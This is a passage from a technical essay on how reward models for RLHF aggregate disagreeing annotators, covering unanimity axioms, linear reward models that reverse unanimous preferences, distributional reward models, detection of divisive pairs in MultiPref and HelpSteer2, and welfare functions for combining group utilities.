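A set of scores can represent any pattern of splits and agreement. The developer gives each group its own score and counts one response as better only if all the scores agree:

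| Response | Group 1's score | Group 2's score | Group 3's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| N | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0 |

N beats Q in every column, while P beats N in Group 1's column and loses to it in Group 2's. This method works for any finite list of responses because each group's ranking is a weak order, which a column of scores can represent. Including M only adds a row, with scores of 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Sometimes fewer columns are enough. Here, the columns for Groups 1 and 2 give the same result without Group 3's. The economist Efe Ok published a representation of this kind for one person's incomplete preferences in 2002.

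But reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so the developer still has to combine the columns, as she would with an ensemble of reward models. Her method of combining them decides which response scores higher when the groups disagree. If she weights the columns by the groups' shares and adds them, P gets 1.1 and N gets 1.3. If Group 1's score for P were 3 instead of 2, P would get 1.5 and win. Group 1's ranking would be the same with either score, so the right score can't be determined from the rankings.

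### Equally good or not comparable

Under the Pareto-extension rule, P and N are equally good. The table leaves them unranked, so they are incomparable for the population as a whole, even though each group can compare them.

Suppose someone corrects a spelling mistake in P and every annotator prefers the corrected version. If P and N had been equally good, the corrected P would now be better than N. But Group 2 still prefers N, so annotators are still split. This kind of disagreement therefore behaves like incomparability rather than equality. A reward model that gives P and N the same score, however, will put P ahead of N after any improvement that raises P's score.

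*Aggregating partially ordered preferences* argues for treating some options as incomparable, because this can resolve a conflict without contradicting anyone. But the paper also proves that Arrow's impossibility theorem extends to incomplete orders under certain conditions, even if the aim is only to find the best options.

### One group in favour and nobody against

Indifferent annotators also make it unclear what counts as unanimous. Suppose Group 2 no longer cares whether the assistant gives P or N, so 40 annotators prefer P and 60 are indifferent.

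Unanimity, which economists call the weak Pareto principle, applies only when everyone strictly prefers the same response, so it doesn't determine how to rank P and N. The strong Pareto principle ranks P higher, because someone strictly prefers it and nobody strictly prefers N. The Pareto-extension rule uses the strong version. If it used the weak one, P and N would tie because 60 people are indifferent, even though the other 40 prefer P.

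Ordinary training satisfies the strong principle if the developer counts each tie as half a win and the model can give each response any score. If nobody prefers B to A, then A does at least as well as B against every other response. If someone also strictly prefers A to B, A gets more than half the wins in their direct comparison, so its Borda score is higher than B's. If the model were fitted to P and N alone, P's share of wins would be 70% and N's 30%, and P would score 0.85 higher.

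### How a trained model can reverse a unanimous preference

Real reward models cannot give every response an arbitrary score. Halpern and colleagues explain that changing the score gap between two responses also changes other gaps, and that a model can fail to score one response above another even when every annotator prefers it.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved this for linear reward models, which score each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. A reward model is linear in this sense when only its last layer is trained and the rest of the language model stays frozen. The proof covers the logistic loss and many others, and it holds even if the developer knows every annotator's complete ranking.

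A smaller example than theirs shows the mechanism. Each response has two features, stance (how strongly it argues for the ban) and clarity. Supporters of the ban, who make up 70% of annotators, give each feature a weight of 1. Opponents, the other 30%, give stance a weight of −1 and ignore clarity.

| Response | Stance | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.02 |

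Supporters rank A over B over C and opponents rank them in reverse, so all three pairs split 70–30. The split is the same whether or not the responses in a pair differ in clarity, and a fit to these pairs gives stance a weight of 0.58 and clarity a weight of zero.

Everyone prefers D to C. Supporters like its extra clarity more than they dislike its stance, and opponents like its stance. The developer adds a comparison of D and C, with as many labels as each of the other pairs. The weights move only to 0.52 for stance and 0.11 for clarity, so D scores 0.003 below C. The two responses are so similar that ranking them correctly hardly reduces the loss. If D differed from C ten times as much, with a stance of −0.1 and a clarity of 0.2, the weights would be 0.06 and 0.99, and D would score higher.

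A gap of 0.003 would hardly affect the assistant. But the reward model also scores responses that nobody has compared. A response with a stance of −1 and a clarity of 2 scores 0.30 below C, even though everyone would prefer it to C for the same reasons as before. If the reference policy produces the two equally often, the optimal policy at $\beta = 10$ produces C about 20 times as often as the response everyone prefers.

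Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the weights to a finite budget. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large gap between the two scores adds to the loss whichever response scores higher, because some annotators preferred the other one. Fitting the model therefore cannot make all the weights large enough to rank every unanimous pair correctly. Most of the weight goes to the differences between responses that are largest or occur most often.

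Majority labels do not solve the problem. Ge and colleagues (2024) prove that a linear model trained on them reproduces the majority ranking if there is one and a linear model can represent it. But they also prove that every linear rule based only on majorities sometimes violates unanimity, although the Copeland rule never does when it can produce any ranking. When no linear model can match all the majorities, such a linear rule has to reverse at least one. Since it uses only the direction of each majority, it treats a vote of 51 to 49 the same as a unanimous one.

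The researchers propose a method that ranks responses from the top down. For each position, it considers the responses that a linear model can place there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. They describe their results as theoretical and do not claim to outperform existing RLHF.

### Larger models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that making a reward model more flexible does not guarantee that it will follow a unanimous preference. For reward models that are polynomials of degree $d$, they construct $d(d+1)+2$ responses, or 4 for a linear model and 112 for degree 10. Two groups disagree about every pair except one. Essentially only one polynomial gives the disputed pairs their best scores, and it decreases in a direction that both groups like. The two responses that both groups rank the same way lie very close together along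 that direction, so the model reverses their order. A similar construction works for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with a suitable limit on the size of their weights.

In these proofs, the researchers choose the model's size first and then design responses that it ranks incorrectly, so a larger model could rank the same responses correctly. A network flexible enough to score every compared response separately would respect unanimity on all of them, though not necessarily on new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their result extends to deeper networks with frozen features and to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Developers also often train the features along with the last layer, and the linear model does not cover this case. The theorems therefore show that fitting a reward model of fixed size does not guarantee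 that it will respect unanimity, but they do not show how often large reward models violate it.

Hollender and Kraiczy point out that unanimity is also rare when there are many annotators. They apply their results mainly to training guided by a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, and treat each principle as a voter. A violation then occurs when a response that is worse than another by every principle still gets the higher score.

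Developers can change the data to restore the guarantee that a linear reward model won't reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and the differences between compared responses all have the same length. For weights of a given size, each group's loss then depends only on the angle between its own weights and the model's. If the model reversed a unanimous preference, turning its weights towards every group's at once would lower the total loss, so the model would not have been the best fit. The guarantee also covers responses that nobody has compared, provided that at least two groups have different weights.

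The differences must have the same length and cover all directions evenly. A developer can rescale them, but covering hundreds of dimensions evenly may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy do not yet know how many comparisons that would take. Even with ideal data, the model may not follow the majority on every pair, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. With two groups, a model that always followed the majority would have to switch entirely from one group's weights to the other's as soon as the balance passed 50%.

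Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the data as given and relax the model. They add a separate correction to each response's linear score, then look for the smallest total correction that puts all the unanimous preferences in the right order. They require the same of majority preferences, but drop some of them where majorities form a cycle. A solution always exists, since the corrections alone could produce any ranking. (They also report an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' 2024 proof, but say that the theorem holds once it is corrected.)

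How much correction the model needs depends on the features. A linear model can represent every ranking if the number of responses is at most one more than the number of features and the responses' feature vectors are affinely independent. With more responses, it cannot represent most rankings. For example, if three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear model can produce only two of the six possible strict rankings.

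The corrections apply only to responses in the dataset, so they are no use for scoring new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second method that also penalises the linear part for each pair it gets wrong, and they tested that part without the corrections. Their data came from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for deliberation. The test used 500 topics, 2,000 statements and 768 features:

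| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry fit | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The researchers counted reversals on the same pairs they had used for fitting, so the results do not show how well either model would rank new statements. Agreement among five people is also weak evidence of agreement in a population. Five people choosing at random would all pick the same statement one time in 16, so some of the reversed preferences may have been unanimous only by chance.

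## Whether trained reward models can tell a split from a tie

No three scores can represent every split in the car example as a tie, but a reward model could still give smaller score gaps to pairs that divide people than to pairs with an agreed winner. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trained models do this, using two existing datasets in which several people had judged the same pair.

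### Two datasets with several annotators per pair

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators. An annotator could prefer either response slightly or significantly, or call the pair a tie. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as significant. Before they released the individual answers, both datasets were public only with the annotators' answers combined, and HelpSteer2's makers had removed the pairs with high disagreement.

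A pair counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This describes 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The split was substantial in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, meaning that each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

These percentages alone do not show that people want different things. If four annotators shared every preference but each picked the wrong response 12% of the time, they would split on about 40% of pairs. To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes:

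| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the assistant is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
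| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. The table partly supports this, since most diverging pairs differ in ways that sensible people could disagree about. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts. They did not ask the same annotators again, so they could not measure how much of the disagreement was persistent.

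Most of the splits are also about how an answer is written, so a reward model that learned to recognise them would mainly have learned which differences in length and format divide English-speaking crowdworkers. It might not recognise a political dispute like the one over cars.

### Gaps on agreed, tied and divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues' standard is that a reward model should score one response much higher than the other when annotators agree that it is better. When annotators disagree, the two scores should be equal, or at least closer together. This means scoring a split more like a tie, so the scores of a model that fully met the standard would not distinguish a split from a tie.

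The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, either on one combined label per pair or on every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. They also tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a larger public model. For the Bradley–Terry models, the measure is the predicted chance that the higher-scoring response wins, which cannot fall below 0.5:

| Bradley–Terry model | Test data | Agreed preference | Agreed tie |
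|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, combined labels | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 8B, all labels | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 8B, combined labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 8B, all labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Skywork 27B | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The models gave ties a smaller gap than agreed preferences, though still a clear one. On diverging pairs, Zhang and colleagues report gaps much like those on agreed preferences, even for the models trained on every label. One of their models predicted HelpSteer2's scores directly, without the Bradley–Terry formula. Trained on combined labels, it gave average gaps of 1.57 points on agreed preferences, 0.86 on ties, 1.22 on all diverging pairs, and 1.34 on the substantial splits. This model partly met the weaker standard of giving diverging pairs a smaller gap than agreed preferences, but it did worse where annotators disagreed most.

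A likely reason is that strong disagreement requires two noticeably different responses. If one answer is long and full of headings and the other is two sentences, some annotators may strongly prefer the first and others the second. But on other prompts the same differences predict which response annotators prefer, and the network applies what it learned there to the prompts that divide them.

Language models that act as judges behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues gave the MultiPref pairs to a judge with the prompt from a popular chatbot benchmark, which allows ties. The judge picked a winner in 73% of pairs where annotators agreed on a preference, 43% where they agreed on a tie and 76% where they were substantially split. A developer who replaces annotators with such a judge would therefore lose most signs of a split before training begins.

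All of these reward models date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Skywork had more than three times as many parameters as the 8B models but favoured one side of a tie more strongly, which gives little reason to expect size alone to help.

### A margin scaled to expected disagreement

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to make the gaps follow disagreement while keeping one score per response. Their method adds a margin $m$ to the logistic loss:

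$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - m\big), \qquad m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of extra judgements on the pair and $k$ is the number that favour the first response. The margin is 1 if the judgements are unanimous and 0 if they divide evenly. A larger margin means that a larger gap is needed for the same loss, so the method widens the gaps on pairs where annotators agree and doesn't change those on evenly divided pairs. For a pair fitted on its own, it raises the gap from 0.85 to 1.04 when annotators divide 70–30, but only from 0.201 to 0.211 when they divide 55–45.

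Collecting ten human judgements for every pair would have cost too much, so Padmakumar and colleagues sampled ten judgements per pair from Llama-3 70B instead. To test the result, they asked three people to estimate, for each of 150 pairs, how many out of ten users would prefer each response. On prompts with several good answers, the margin raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with one correct answer, the correlation stayed at 0.80. However, it fell on two of the six datasets, and the reward model was small by 2024 standards.

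The test measures agreement with three people's guesses about other users, and the margins depend on how much one language model's answers vary. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models can stand in for a varied population.

Even with perfect judgements, the margin could not tell a split from a tie. Padmakumar and colleagues want the method to cover both contested answers and pairs of paraphrases, but an even vote gives a margin of 0 in both cases.

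### Giving each response a range of scores

A different approach gives each response a distribution of scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry model is the special case of this approach in which the difference between two responses' scores follows a logistic distribution of fixed width. Distributional reward models let the width vary, so a response that people judge very differently can have a wide spread.

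Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as distributional preference learning. In their mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and the scores follow a normal distribution. The loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y^+)-\mu(y^-)}{\sqrt{\sigma(y^+)^2+\sigma(y^-)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Another version spreads each response's probability over ten fixed scores.

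The votes on one pair do not determine the spreads, just as they did not determine Khorasani and colleagues' noise scale. Estimating the spreads requires comparisons with other responses, because a response with a wide spread will fairly often lose to weak responses and beat strong ones.

The car example shows how this works. Ordinary training misjudged every pair by 13 percentage points, but a mean-and-variance model can match all three pairwise shares. Setting Q's mean to 0 and N's to 1 fixes the scale:

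| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.32 | 2.51 | −4.52 |
| N | 1.00 | near 0 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0.00 | near 0 | 0.00 |

The model now predicts that P beats N 55% of the time and beats Q 70% of the time, and that N almost always beats Q. It also gives P the widest range of scores. Six adjustable numbers can easily match three shares, so the exact fit isn't evidence that the model describes the annotators correctly. The same shares could have come from 100 people who all waver about P, and the fitted spread would be just as wide.

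Siththaranjan and colleagues accept this breadth. They aim to detect what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but that the reward model cannot see. An annotator's identity is hidden context, and so are her errors and her reading of the instructions. Their measure of it for a whole dataset is

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

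The variance and the average are computed over responses. An $r^2$ of 1 means that the responses' own features explain all the variation in scores, and a low value means that hidden context explains most of it. In the table above, $r^2$ is 0.13.

To test the measure, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in one part and the less harmful response in the other. The prompts in the two parts differed so much that a model could tell which objective applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. With the mean-and-variance model, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The version with ten fixed scores gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

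Both versions detected the conflict that the researchers had put into the data. But their values for the same data differ so much that an $r^2$ of 0.53 could indicate two conflicting objectives in one version and a single objective in the other. The experiment created this conflict by mixing two sets of instructions, which made it sharper and more regular than most groups of annotators would produce.

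### Choosing by the bottom of the range

A developer can use the spread to avoid responses that some people would judge very badly. She ranks responses by a low quantile of their scores instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1% quantile, the value that a response's score falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, this value is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations.

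They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. Each of 187 prompts came with one safe and one harmful response, and the researchers counted how often the harmful one scored higher. All the models in this table learned from both objectives:

| Score used | Harmful response scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
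| Mean-and-variance model, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance model, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten fixed scores, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten fixed scores, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A harmful answer to a jailbreak is often the more helpful one, so helpfulness and harmlessness conflict and the answer's reward distribution is wide. Scoring by the quantile penalises that spread. Without the quantile, the models with distributions did somewhat worse than the ordinary one. The reward models were based on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, and the researchers scored existing responses without training an assistant, so the results do not show how an assistant would behave after reinforcement learning.

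A cautious developer wants the safe answer to a jailbreak, but caution is harder to define in the car example. P, the argument for the ban, has the highest mean. The balanced answer, N, overtakes it at any quantile below 45%, and Q, the argument against the ban, overtakes it at any quantile below 30%. These are the percentages of comparisons that P loses to each. At the 1% quantile, N ranks first and Q outranks P, although 70 of 100 annotators prefer P to Q. A very low quantile lets a small minority push a response down the ranking, much as the Pareto-extension rule lets it block a preference.

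### Learning from ties and strong preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss ignores tie labels and treats slight and significant preferences alike. Zhang and colleagues built a mean-and-variance model that uses all of this information. It treats the difference $r_A - r_B$ between two responses' scores as normally distributed, with variance

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

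The correlation $\rho$ allows for annotators who judge similar responses similarly. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 corresponds to a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 to a slight preference, and anything larger to a significant preference. The model thus predicts a probability $p_\ell$ for each of five labels $\ell$. Training compares these with the shares $q_\ell$ of annotators who gave each label, and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

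$$\sum_\ell q_\ell \log\frac{q_\ell}{p_\ell}$$

With these labels, an even split and general indifference no longer lead to the same fit. Both make the means equal, but they require different spreads:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference | Significant preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 62% |

The narrow distribution fits well if every annotator calls the pair a tie, and the wide one fits well if half significantly prefer one response and half significantly prefer the other. Models with a single tie parameter for the whole dataset could not distinguish these cases.

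To flag a new pair as diverging, Zhang and colleagues calculate $|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$, with $\lambda$ chosen using 500 separate examples. They treat a low value as a warning, since it occurs when the means are close compared with the spreads. For ordinary reward models, the warning was a small gap between the scores. Zhang and colleagues measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a random substantial split gets a stronger warning than a random comparison pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

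| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Classifier of scores from 1 to 5 | not applicable | 0.648 |

The ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing at telling a split from a tie, so a small gap between two responses' scores does not indicate that annotators are split. The best distributional model on each dataset scored about 0.16 higher. For MultiPref this was Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model, and for HelpSteer2 it was a classifier that predicts how many annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5. Both predicted annotators' preferences about as accurately as the ordinary models.

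An AUROC of 0.615 is still weak for practical use. If the warning scores for substantial splits and for other pairs were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that caught half of the substantial splits would also flag about a third of the other pairs. At MultiPref's rate of 11% substantial splits, only about 15% of the flagged pairs would be substantial splits. The AUROC also does not measure how well the models separate splits from ties, because it is a single figure for the whole detection task.

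Zhang and colleagues also used their classifier to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Of the 50 prompts it ranked most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 8 could be read in several ways. This suggests the classifier can find disputes outside its training data, although the result needs comparison with a random sample of 50 prompts.

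### When a wide spread is not a disagreement

Annotators can differ widely in how they score each response and still agree on how the two compare. Suppose P* is a reworded copy of P that every annotator considers exactly as good. Supporters of the ban like both and opponents dislike both, so each response's scores have a standard deviation of 2.51. The two scores vary together from one annotator to the next, so nobody disagrees about the pair. But because the means are equal and the spreads are wide, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a strong warning of a split when the pair is actually a tie.

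The same thing happens with a unanimous preference. If P* corrects a spelling mistake and everyone scores it 0.1 higher, all 100 annotators prefer it. A model that treats the two scores as independent predicts that only 51% will.

HelpSteer2's labelling method can produce this pattern without any political disagreement. If a strict annotator scores two responses 1 and 2 and a generous one scores them 4 and 5, both responses get widely spread scores, yet the annotators agree on which is better.

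Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss and the 2026 ordinal model both assume that the scores are independent. Zhang and colleagues instead set $\rho$ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. Everyone calls the pair with the reworded copy a tie, so $\rho$ can reach 1 and training need not shrink the spreads. Nobody calls the pair with the corrected copy a tie, so $\rho$ is 0 and the scores are again wrongly treated as independent.

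Zhang and colleagues also use $\rho$ only in training, since it comes from labels that a new pair does not have. Their warning formula instead uses $\sigma_A + \sigma_B$, the largest standard deviation that the difference between the two scores could have. The difference reaches that maximum when everyone who scores one response higher scores the other proportionally lower. The sum therefore measures how much people could disagree about the pair, but whether they do depends on the correlation, which the model does not predict. A model that kept a separate score for each group would avoid the problem, because it would compare P and P* within each group.

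### Uncertain models and divided people

Spread can also reflect what the network has failed to learn. If it has seen few responses like the one it is scoring, it may be unable to predict which would win, and wide distributions are one way to predict close to 50%. Siththaranjan and colleagues say their spread is not meant to represent this uncertainty and should remain even with unlimited data. But real datasets are limited, and their loss does not separate the two sources of spread. Zhang and colleagues train on several answers per pair, which gives the network direct examples of how far people differ, but the spread for a new response is still a prediction and may be wrong. A developer could retrain with more labels to see which spreads shrink, since more data should reduce the network's uncertainty but not the annotators' disagreement.

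The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reads a prompt and a response and predicts a distribution over quality scores from 1 to 9, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to the nine digits. The paper treats the variance of this distribution as a measure of the model's confidence, and also claims that a distribution with several peaks can capture disagreement among annotators. An appendix describes this as disagreement about how much better the winner is. For example, one annotator might call the two responses good and normal, while another might call them good and bad. This description does not cover annotators who prefer opposite responses.

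The training loss creates a further difficulty. If $p_A(s)$ is the probability that response A scores $s$, the model predicts that A beats B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_A(s) \sum_{t<s} p_B(t)$$

and training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the response that won. Equal scores do not count as a win for either side. Suppose indifferent annotators toss coins, so that A and B each win half of the time. If the model were certain that both deserved a 5, it would give each side a winning probability of zero and the loss would be infinite. The loss is lowest when the scores never coincide and each response wins half of the time, for example when B always scores 5 and A scores 1 or 9 with equal probability. A's distribution then looks like the verdict of two hostile camps, although nobody cares which response wins. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' version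 with fixed scores, equal scores count as half a win, so two certain 5s would fit the coin tosses perfectly.

A network trained on many pairs would not reach this extreme for each one. The ordinal model, built on Qwen2.5 models from 2024, did better overall than the earlier reward models it was compared with. On a separate test of whether its confidence matched its accuracy, the average error was 10.6%, compared with 26.7% before training, and it fell to 5.2% when the researchers added labels for absolute quality. These results support reading the spread as confidence about quality. To support reading it as disagreement, the researchers would have to compare it with several annotators' answers on the same pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did with MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

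## How much each group should count

Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so a developer who has a range of scores must combine them into one. Her method determines how much one group's gain counts against another's loss. Economists call such a method a welfare function. It combines everyone's utilities, which are numbers for how good an outcome is for each person, into one number for the whole population. Unlike rankings, utilities show how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another.

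### Utilities for the three groups

Suppose the developer somehow knew how good each response in the car example is for each group, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Response | Group 1 (40%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, for the ban | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| N, balanced | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Q, against the ban | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Write $s_g$ for a group's share of the population and $u_g(y)$ for its utility from response $y$. She could combine the utilities in several ways:

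- Average utility is $\sum_g s_g\,u_g(y)$. It gives every person the same weight, as utilitarians recommend.
- The worst-off group's utility is $\min_g u_g(y)$. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, associate this rule with the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for the arrangement that is best for the worst-off member of a group.
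- Nash welfare is $\prod_g u_g(y)^{s_g}$. Because it multiplies utilities, a loss of 0.1 matters more to a group that has little than to one that has a lot.
- The average minus a penalty for spread is the average utility less $c$ times the standard deviation of utilities. Ge and colleagues suggest it as a way to avoid responses that are very good for some people and very bad for others.

N averages 0.81 and P averages 0.67. Suppose Group 1 dislikes the balanced answer, N, more than the table shows and gets only 0.1 from it. Group 1 still ranks P over N over Q, so every group's ranking stays the same, but N's average falls to 0.61, below P's.

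| Welfare function | P | N | N if Group 1 gets 0.1 | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Worst-off group | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 0 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.19 | −0.08 |

Rankings therefore don't determine which response has the higher average. The worst-off rule picks N in both cases because Group 2 gets nothing from P.

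Bakker and colleagues use a family of welfare functions, called isoelastic, that links the average, Nash welfare and the worst-off rule:

$$W_\gamma(y) = \Big[\sum_g s_g\,u_g(y)^{1-\gamma}\Big]^{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

$\gamma$ measures aversion to inequality. At $\gamma = 0$ the formula gives the average. It approaches Nash welfare as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the worst-off group's utility as $\gamma$ grows without limit. When Group 1 gets 0.1 from N, P leads at $\gamma = 0$ but N overtakes it once $\gamma$ passes 0.40, so a fairly mild aversion to inequality is enough to change which option leads.

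The penalty for spread is not in this family, and a large penalty can violate unanimity. With $c = 3$ and Group 1's utility for N at 0.1, Q scores −0.54, N −0.64 and P −0.65. Q ranks first because its utilities are the most equal, even though all 100 annotators prefer N to Q. An isoelastic function cannot rank Q above N here, because raising everyone's utility never lowers its result.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

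Arrow objected that nobody can compare one person's utility with another's. All these functions require some comparison of that kind, though not always the same one.

Average utility requires a common unit across groups. If we halve all of Group 2's utilities in the first table, its preferences stay the same, but N's average drops to 0.66 and P wins. Halving one group's utilities doesn't change the ranking under Nash welfare, because it multiplies the result for every response by the same factor. Nash welfare requires a meaningful zero instead. The worst-off rule requires comparable utility levels, so that we can meaningfully say one group is worse off than another.

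When Group 1 gets 0.1 from N, adding 0.2 to all of Group 2's utilities leaves P's lead in average utility at 0.06. But the worst-off rule switches to P, because P's worst-off group now has 0.2 and N's has 0.1. Nash welfare also switches to P, by 0.60 to 0.41.

Shirali and colleagues argue for using the average reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to all of one person's rewards does not change her labels, so different sets of rewards can fit the same labels. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards ranks the responses the same way for every set that fits the labels, which excludes the worst-off rule and Nash welfare. They weight people equally because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

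The average also has a practical advantage over the Borda ranking because it does not depend on which responses the developer sampled. Shirali and colleagues estimated preferences from 1,519 Pew survey questions and found that changing how often each answer option was sampled could change the Borda ranking for 306 of them.

Their proof shows that comparison labels alone cannot support the worst-off rule, not that the rule is wrong. A developer who also asked which responses people find acceptable would have some evidence about levels. The average has a similar weakness because it needs a common unit, which the Bradley–Terry model supplies only by assumption. That model assigns large differences in reward to a person who chooses very consistently. She may care a great deal or just read carefully, but the average gives her the same influence either way.

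Even with a common unit, the average ignores how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but Nash welfare is higher for the first response (2 versus 1.73). Shirali and colleagues accept that how to combine people's utilities is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

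### When a group hardly cares

Group 3 finds P and N equally good, so it has no effect on the difference between their averages. In the first table, N's lead of 0.14 is Group 2's gain of 0.30 (30% of the population times 1) minus Group 1's loss of 0.16 (40% times 0.4). Group 3 also contributes equally to P and N under any isoelastic function, so it cannot reverse their order.

Under a penalty for spread, a group that is indifferent between two answers can still change which one scores higher, because the penalty depends on how far its utility is from the other groups'. With $c = 2$ and Group 1's utility for N at 0.1, P scores higher than N if Group 3's utility is 0.9 for both answers, but N scores higher if Group 3's utility is 0 for both.

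When ties count as half a win, an indifferent group only moves the pairwise share closer to one half, but when annotators are forced to choose, it can decide the result. A slight preference can also have a large effect on the labels. Suppose Group 3 comes to prefer P to N by 0.01 and always answers accordingly. P's average utility rises by only 0.003, but its lead over N in the labels grows from 40–30 to 70–30. P's total across its two comparisons rises from 1.25 to 1.40 and N's falls from 1.45 to 1.30, so ordinary training now ranks P first.

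Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, warn that a reward model will ignore a minority if most people weakly prefer an outcome that severely disadvantages it. They cite an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather read about something other than grants for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which helps most users a little but badly hurts the students who need the money.

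Suppose leaving out the grants raises utility by 0.05 for each of the 80% who don't need them and lowers it by 0.8 for each of the other 20%. Average utility falls by 0.12, but if everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, 80% of the labels still favour leaving out the grants.

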